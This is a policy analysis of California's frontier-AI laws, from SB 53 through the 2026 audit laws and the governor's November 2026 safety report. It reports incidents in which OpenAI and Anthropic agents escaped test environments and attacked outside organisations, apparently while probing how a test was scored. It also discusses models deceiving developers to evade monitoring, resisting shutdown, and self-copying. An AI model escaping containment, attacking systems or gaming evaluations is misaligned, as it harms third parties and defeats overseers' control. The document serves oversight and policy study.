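Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers of its report. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June. It took no position on any bill.

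Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should get them to publish what they know. But developers also have a commercial interest in the answers, so other people need to be able to check them. In 2024, an index of major developers gave them an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. The group's main recommendations were:

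- developers should publish more about their training data, their safety and security practices, and their tests before release;
- outside researchers should have legal protection when they test models for risks, because companies' terms of service often forbid it;
- lawmakers should consider protecting whistleblowers who report a danger or a breach of company safety policy, even if nobody has broken the law;
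- developers should have to report harmful incidents to the government, and users should be able to, with a narrow list of reportable harms at first.

The group considered third-party risk assessment essential. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and they don't depend on the company for money.

Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" in 2024, and the report contains only part of one. It collects signs that models had become more dangerous since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But most of this evidence came from developers or earlier research, and the report makes no forecast of its own. It notes that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

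They also argued that lawmakers don't need to wait for harm to occur, and that predictions, simulations and historical comparisons also count as evidence. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. This position is closer to that of SB 1047's supporters than to Newsom's in his veto message.

Some people who commented on the draft wanted rules for particular uses of AI. The report listed such rules among the subjects outside its scope, which its authors had based on their understanding of the governor's request. So although Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how AI is used, the report that followed was mostly about the models themselves.

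### Complaints about liability and delay

Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argued that people injured by AI should be able to hold the company responsible, as they can with other products. Harris had reviewed a draft of the report, and he and Mehta Stein complained that the group had not seriously considered this. Because the report came out more than halfway through the legislative year, they expected liability bills to stall until at least 2026. They compared Newsom's request for a study to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies.

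The complaint about liability is fair, since the paper mentions liability mainly as something companies could reduce by being more open. The prediction of delay was too pessimistic, because in October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which lets injured chatbot users sue, and AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI. But neither law is about catastrophes, and SB 53 does not create liability for them either. The tobacco comparison seems harsh, since the paper uses that industry to show why companies should not be able to hide their research.

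The study also seems to have strengthened SB 53. In June, Mehta Stein and Harris described the bill as covering whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. By 8 July, Wiener had added requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or other training by the developer, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 afterwards would qualify. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost.

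SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and suit a wide range of tasks. SB 1047 had no such requirement. A specialised biology model would therefore probably fall outside SB 53 however much computation was used to train it, although Newsom had warned in 2024 about "smaller, specialized models".

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small lab owned by a large technology company therefore counts as a large developer.

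Suppose a well-funded startup with almost no revenue trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million at $2 per chip-hour. SB 1047 would have applied in full. Under SB 53, the startup must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a safety plan or a risk assessment.

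SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
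- evade the control of its developer or user.

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

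The law sets no minimum standard. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. However, a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it for not doing so, which makes voluntary promises enforceable.

It also gives companies a reason to promise little. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate measures" before release is much harder to break than one that specifies a test and a passing score. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer complied.

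When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it and many other leading companies already did most of this. The law therefore required little new work from them, but Anthropic argued that without it, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

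Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is one of the law's more useful requirements, because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears about it.

### Critical safety incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Four kinds of event count:

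- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

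Only the last of these can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to death or injury. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. But they also wrote that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, and the theft of a dangerous model would surely be one.

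### Whistleblowers, penalties and CalCompute

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

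An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This standard is much easier on workers than the "solely based on" test in AB 2575, the vetoed bill on clinicians. Because breaking a published framework violates SB 53, employees are also protected when they report a breach of company policy, as the expert group had suggested. Engineers outside the safety team have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law.

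The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The $10 million figure in some accounts comes from an earlier version of the bill. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it.

SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the CalCompute cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides money. By the same date and every year after, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

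### What the legislature cut

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that Wiener had accepted, including annual independent audits. The committee supported the audits by arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. The audits would not have started until 2030 because few firms were able to audit AI developers.

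Amendments on 5 September removed the audits. According to the committee's September analysis, this and many other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. California returned to audits in separate legislation in 2026.

The July version would also have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer starting in 2027. Adding developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, would still have required a new law. But if such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to tell the legislature promptly and propose a response. The enacted text leaves out these provisions and keeps only the finding on smaller developers mentioned earlier, which adds that more legislation may be needed.

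A less noticeable change narrowed the bill's coverage of cyberattacks. The July version counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack as dangerous. The final definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside this definition, whatever the damage. SB 1047 would have covered at least some of these attacks because it included models that gave precise instructions.

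The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes after the September amendments. They quoted the expert report's warning about small developers with powerful models and argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They also called the $1 million penalty excessive for paperwork errors and wanted at least 60 days to fix violations. Their point about small developers is good, but the revenue test they criticised was meant to spare startups, and legislators had just raised it from $100 million to $500 million to try to satisfy opponents.

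The Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener had complained that he got no such help with SB 1047. He did not say which changes came from the governor's staff.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The July column includes the amendments Wiener accepted that month.

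| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training computation | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Type of model | Any | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| Safety plan | Detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance | Published in specific detail | Published, with no set level of detail |
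| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | No specific rule |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
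| Theft of weights | Reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with possible damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
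| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Changes to the trigger | State agency resets the computation threshold | Attorney General, within limits | Legislature, with yearly advice |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a model that took $500 million of computation to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the penalty for a single violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company the law can penalise. SB 53's penalty is easier to impose, though, because the state does not have to show harm or an imminent threat. It can penalise a large developer just for failing to publish a document.

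### What became of the veto's objections

SB 53 is hard to reconcile with what Newsom wrote about model size, because it sets a computation threshold and does almost nothing about small models. It encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and its whistleblower rules cover those models too. A company that makes only small models has no duties under the law. Despite its hacking ability, GLM-5.3 almost certainly took too little computation to meet the threshold.

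SB 53's requirements also have little to do with how people use AI. Developers have to list a model's intended uses, but none of their duties depend on whether it is used in a hospital, to make hiring decisions or to handle sensitive data. The same requirements apply to a frontier model used only to correct spelling and one that helps run a power grid.

The size trigger is defensible because a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. If SB 1047 had covered a harmless model by mistake, its developer would have had to pay for annual audits, whereas under SB 53 it mostly has to publish documents that large companies already write. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's strict standards for basic functions, and the legislature responded by loosening the standards.

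SB 53's lighter duties do not address dangerous models below its threshold. Newsom seems to have dropped his 2024 objection that leaving out such models could create a false sense of security. When he signed SB 53, he wrote that Californians "can have greater confidence" that developers were acting responsibly, although it covered fewer developers in full and required less of them than SB 1047 would have.

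SB 53 came closer to meeting Newsom's demand for evidence. He waited for the expert study and then signed a bill that followed much of its advice on transparency, incidents and whistleblowers. But the law lacks the outside checks that the experts considered essential, and it does not protect independent researchers who test models. It therefore supports trust more than verification in a "trust but verify" approach. The experts also advised against using computation alone to decide what the law covers. SB 53 adds a revenue test, but revenue indicates what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its model is.

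SB 53 requires the safety protocols Newsom called necessary in 2024, and the Attorney General can enforce them. He had also wanted "severe" consequences, but those in SB 53 are hard to describe that way.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not mention SB 1047, computation or small models. The word "use" appears only where he says the law establishes oversight of the "use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI, a phrase that also appears in the expert report. He calls the report a roadmap for balancing innovation with public safety, and devotes much of the letter to the need for national standards. He did not have to explain himself, so his silence is weaker evidence than an open reversal would be. Still, he used the letter to explain why he supported the bill and left out the objection he had stressed most in 2024.

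### The first year and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. State records give the public little to judge it by so far, because incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, around the time Newsom leaves office, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will publish annual reports with anonymised totals. Because the law covers only a few companies, the totals may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

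The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. Even if the agents ran on frontier models, the attack would not fit the first three kinds of incident, because it caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its own developer, which breaking into another company's systems does not do by itself. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, and if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

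SB 1047's definition fits the attack better, because it included models acting without a user's request. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the attack had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, as the bill required. But the state would have been much more likely to receive an official report within days.

OpenAI may have had other duties under SB 53. The law requires the company's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, and requires the company to follow that framework. Whether OpenAI broke the law would therefore depend on what it had promised. This is a weakness of letting developers write their own rules, because two companies could have the same accident and only the one with the more careful framework would be in violation.

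### The federal order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. It told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the department considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override conflicting state laws. The proposed law would leave child safety and some other areas to the states, but not the regulation of frontier models.

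An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so developers still had to comply with SB 53. To remove that duty, the administration would need a court ruling or a valid federal law or regulation that overrides the state's rules.

The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 53 could be vulnerable to such a challenge because it consists mostly of disclosure duties. Bommasani and colleagues noted that courts are more likely to uphold such duties if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duties are not too burdensome. A model's release date easily passes that test. A company's assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe is more open to dispute, although SB 53 lets the company decide what to write. California can also point out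 that a federal court refused to block AB 2013, the state's law on training data.

Newsom had tried to prepare for federal rules. In his signing message, he praised a provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict. He also asked the legislature to align state law with any national standards while keeping SB 53's "high bar". The December order contained no reporting standard, so developers could not use it to comply under that provision. SB 53 also states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI without writing its own safety rules, California's requirements would lapse.

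## The 2026 audit laws, executive order and safety report

In 2026 the legislature passed two bills on independent audits, which it had cut from SB 53. On 9 September Newsom signed both, SB 813 by Senator McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan. They regulate auditors of AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire one. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger measures. Their report, which he released on 18 November, proposes several that resemble parts of SB 1047.

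### Rules for auditors

AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check AI systems against state law, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers how auditors should judge a system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, explains that a new state commission would write two kinds of standards. Minimum standards would set out what a system must do to comply with California law, while advanced standards would identify systems that go well beyond that and follow the best emerging practices. The state would designate the most capable auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which could apply the advanced standards.

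For example, an ordinary auditor could check whether a frontier developer had followed the safety framework it published under SB 53. An IVO could also judge whether the framework was any good, which matters because SB 53 lets developers write their own.

The laws will take time to have any effect. The June version gave the state until July 2027 to set up the commission, with the governor appointing five of its seven members. California is due to certify IVOs by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

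SB 813 fits the 2024 veto message better than SB 53 does. The bill's June version had no size threshold and directed the commission to start with systems and uses that state law already covers. Its advanced standards had to account for a system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, and the people it affects.

The committee illustrated the value of audits with a case from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program that put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. An audit exposed this, and the company's president defended the practice as the reason for building the system. Outside auditors can find faults like this that the owner doesn't want to fix.

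SB 813 works only if companies agree to an audit. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline. The June version also said that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. Even so, several technology trade associations opposed the bill, and seven senators voted against an earlier version, which passed with 31 votes. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill.

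Adam's Law, which Newsom signed the next day, requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots, which will create some demand for auditors. California still did not require audits of frontier models.

### The attacks of July 2026

Newsom said he was going further because of the recent behaviour of AI agents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that he was responding to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations.

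OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

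None of this came close to the mass casualties SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But the attacks showed that models could do damage while acting largely on their own and that leading companies could fail to contain them, a danger the bill's opponents could still call hypothetical in 2024.

### The September order

On 18 September Newsom told the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. He asked how California could:

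- require outside safety evaluators at AI companies;
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish;
- require a "kill switch", a way to shut off a dangerous model in an emergency;
- expand incident reports to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Newsom also told agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The order placed no new duties on developers, which would require a law.

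Senator Wiener praised the order and said the framework he had laid out in 2024 was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". His claim was reasonable, because SB 1047 included audits, a shutdown requirement and reports on models that acted without a user's request.

Four outside experts advised the agencies: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to regulate AI; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Newsom's earlier expert group had taken no position on legislation, but this time he asked directly for changes to the law.

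### State standards and independent testing

Under the proposals in the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

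This is a clear departure from SB 53. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices while it gathers evidence for later policy. The public has seen little of this evidence, because the state's first annual reports are not due until January 2027. The November recommendations are therefore based more on attacks that the companies disclosed than on anything published under SB 53.

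Under the proposals, IVOs would need a state licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the developer would have kept the unredacted audit report and shown it to the Attorney General on request.

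Continuous testing also suits the problem better than SB 1047's yearly audits. An auditor who visited every January would not have learned about a badly configured test in April until nine months later. An evaluator working inside the company would at least have had a chance to notice that the test environment could reach the internet.

Evaluators will struggle to be independent if AI companies choose and pay them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. Auditors can also depend on the companies to fund their work. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge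 for their models, and Stan writes that OpenAI paid for them.

The report suggests that lawmakers consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. It also says the state should be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that lacks expertise or independence. Assigning evaluations seems more useful, because an auditor that depends on repeat business may go easy on a client without doing anything that would justify losing its licence.

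### Emergency shutdown

Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the shutdown power would be for emergencies in which a developer cannot or will not bring a dangerous AI system under control. The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it.

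*California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies*, an Arabic-language article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes the "kill switch" as a set of procedures that developers would prepare with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a model. Independent testers would regularly check that the procedures worked, and that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy its components to other servers.

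The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. If a model's agents were attacking a power company, officials might order the developer to disable the agents but let customers keep using the model to summarise documents. This limit partly addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint about strict rules for basic functions, because a complete shutdown would affect those functions too.

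The shutdown power would have been little use against the attack that helped prompt it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not learn until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Nobody could have sent OpenAI an order in time. The power is more likely to help with a slow or repeated danger, or with a company that knows about a problem and refuses to act.

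It also does little about models whose weights are public. Al Bayan writes that the report concedes that disabling models already running on independent servers is difficult. SB 1047's shutdown duty had the same limit. The state could order a developer to stop offering an open model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

### Faster and wider incident reports

Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from SB 53's 15 days, and 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If these rules had covered the Hugging Face attack and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 22 July, compared with 4 August under the 15-day limit.

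A wider definition of an incident would probably matter more than the shorter deadline, because SB 53 may not have required any report on that attack. The September order had specifically called for a definition that covered such cases.

Early reports will contain mistakes, since a company often needs weeks to work out what its agents did. Lawmakers could therefore ask for a short first notice and a full account later. The aim in the first two days is mainly to warn other possible victims.

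### A cap on AI that develops AI

The report's most unusual proposal would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. If each new system were better at research than the last, progress could become too fast for people to test the results. The proposal would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

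Suppose a developer uses 10 percent of its research computing power for experiments that AI agents design and run, and the share rises to 60 percent within a year. State officials would see this change in the disclosures and could set a limit if they thought it had become dangerous. They would still have to decide which experiments count as the agents' work. An engineer may approve an agent's experiments without really understanding them, and a company could use that approval to argue that a human was in charge.

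The cap would be a standby power for use when automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign website, quotes this sentence and disagrees with it. The organisers want lawmakers to impose a cap now because they think government moves more slowly than the technology, so clear evidence of danger may come too late.

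The campaign is right about the risk of delay, but the state does not yet have the disclosures that would help it choose a number for an immediate cap. A sensible compromise would be to require the disclosures first and set a date for deciding on a cap.

### Which developers the proposals cover

The new standards probably apply to major developers of advanced models, as UA.News says, because the report keeps SB 53's category of large frontier developers and proposes to widen it. The governor's office announced them as "baseline standards for all AI developers", which suggests that they also cover small models.

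That category currently requires both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the report's proposal, a company could also qualify through significant investment in AI research and development, whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI. AVERI's comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions.

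This would close one of SB 53's gaps, because a well-funded startup with almost no revenue would presumably count as a large developer under the new test. The number of other companies the test added would depend on the amount lawmakers chose.

The main proposals apply as follows:

| Proposal | Who it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| State standards | Large developers of advanced models | Throughout a model's development and use |
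| Independent testing | The same | Continuously |
| Shutdown procedures | Developers of large AI systems | Before any emergency, with regular tests |
| Shutdown orders | Developers that cannot or will not contain a danger | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control |
| Incident reports | Frontier developers, if lawmakers keep SB 53's scope | Within 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk |
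| Cap on automated AI research | Developers that use AI to develop AI | Once the work creates a material risk of catastrophe |

A criterion based on research spending again depends on what a developer can afford, although Newsom questioned in 2024 whether regulation should depend on a model's cost. If lawmakers also keep the computation threshold, the standards and testing would still not cover a cheap but capable model such as GLM-5.3.

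### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

The table uses the recommendations that the governor's office and the press described.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | November 2026 report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developer's own protocol, with a duty of reasonable care | Baseline standards set by the state | Stricter |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Continuous testing by licensed IVOs | Returned, stronger |
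| Choice of auditor | Developer | State might assign evaluations | New |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required, with regular tests | Returned, stronger |
| Order to shut a model down | Attorney General could ask a court | State could order it directly | New |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours, or 24 | Returned, shorter |
| Automated AI research | No specific rule | Disclosure and a possible cap | New |
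| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Adds contractors and former employees to SB 53's protections | Mostly returned |
| CalCompute | Depended on state funding | A surcharge on auditors' fees | Returned, with a source of money |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No general ban announced | Missing |
| Large buyers of computing power | Operators had to identify them | No such rule announced | Missing |
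| Liability for harm | Possible damages | No new liability announced | Missing |

The proposals go further than the bill Newsom vetoed on audits, shutdowns and incident reports. Under SB 1047, the state would mostly have judged a developer's choices afterwards and would have had to go to court to stop the developer. Under the proposals, officials would set standards in advance and could order a developer to stop before a judge reviewed the order.

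Without a general ban on risky releases, the practical difference from SB 1047 depends largely on what the state can do when a model fails a test. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says the report would let the state require corrective action. The difference may be small if that includes delaying a release. But if officials can only order a fix after release, customers could be using the model in the meantime.

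The surcharge for CalCompute would probably not raise much. If ten companies each paid auditors $5 million a year and the state added 10 percent, it would raise $5 million, enough to rent about 285 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. A cluster of 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year at the same rate, so the legislature would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

### The missing liability

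Liability is the most important omission. CalMatters listed clearer legal liability for harm as one of the main parts of SB 1047, along with audits and the kill switch, both of which returned in November.

If an escaped AI agent destroyed a small company's network, the new proposals would require the developer to report the incident quickly and would let the state order it to contain the agent. The company would gain no new right to compensation. It would have to sue under general law, such as negligence, and the developer would probably argue that passing its safety tests showed it had taken reasonable care.

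Liability also gives a developer a reason to deal with dangers that the official tests miss, which is valuable when the technology changes faster than the standards. But it works poorly for the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage. SB 1047 included both testing before release and liability afterwards, which serve different purposes.

In the week Newsom released the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for the attacks by its agents. The suit tests how far existing law goes. The case for a separate liability law will be weaker if Bonta wins, but if he loses because current law does not fit harm by autonomous agents, lawmakers will have a specific gap to fix.

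### Harms outside the report

The November report deals only with catastrophic risk. It does not cover automated discrimination, job losses or threats to children, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Some of its authors say a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test models for other harms.

This is partly right, because a licensing office and conflict-of-interest rules would be useful for any kind of audit. But different audits require quite different skills. Someone who can tell whether a model would help build a weapon may know nothing about fair hiring, and a hiring tool needs testing with the employer's own applicants and data.

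Newsom's report left out chatbots for children and automated dismissals, which he had recently addressed in separate laws. This gave the report much the same basic approach as SB 1047, Wiener's bill, which Newsom had criticised in 2024 for concentrating on powerful models regardless of how people used them.

### Reactions to the report

The governor's office published only favourable reactions, including a claim that Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if he got the recommendations into law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had expected the kill switch to be rather silly but found the report useful on how such a power should work. He also pointed out that the report left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs.

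Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a detailed roadmap but expected disputes over cost, timing and the division of power between the states and the federal government. Fathom had sponsored SB 813 and wants IVOs to become the main way of controlling catastrophic risk, so his praise is unsurprising.

Anthropic was cautiously positive about the report. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar had helped lead Newsom's first expert group while president of the Carnegie Endowment.

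Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for stricter rules in some respects. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. In 2024 Anthropic had recommended developing such tests gradually because nobody yet knew what to measure.

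Anthropic's accompanying proposal gives more detail about what evaluators need. They would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could publish their disagreements with the company. This right to publish would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, even if it had paid for the review.

By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would accept third-party monitoring. But technology trade associations had opposed SB 813, which requires nothing of developers, so they are unlikely to welcome compulsory tests. CalMatters reported that President Trump dismissed the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". A state cap on AI research would conflict directly with his policy of speeding it up.

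### The special session and the next governor

Newsom had no time left in the regular legislative session to turn the recommendations into law. The two-year session ended on 30 November, and all unfinished bills expired. He had first suggested a special session in September. In late November he said he was ready to call one if legislative leaders were willing, and that he wanted new AI rules within 30 days. In KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), he estimated that leaving the rules to his successor would delay them by five or six months.

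The calendar made this unlikely. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that Newsom would have to call a session and hope that both houses convened in early December.

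A special session could still bring laws into effect much sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that laws passed in one could take effect immediately. The state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for that. Otherwise, they take effect on the 91st day after the special session ends. If lawmakers had finished on 20 December, that would have been late March 2027. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028.

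On 1 December Newsom announced that, to save more time, he planned to issue an executive order the following week letting agencies begin administrative work on AI laws the legislature had not yet passed. Agencies could draft procedures and find staff, but they could not make a developer accept a test or obey a shutdown order. The work would be wasted if lawmakers chose a different approach.

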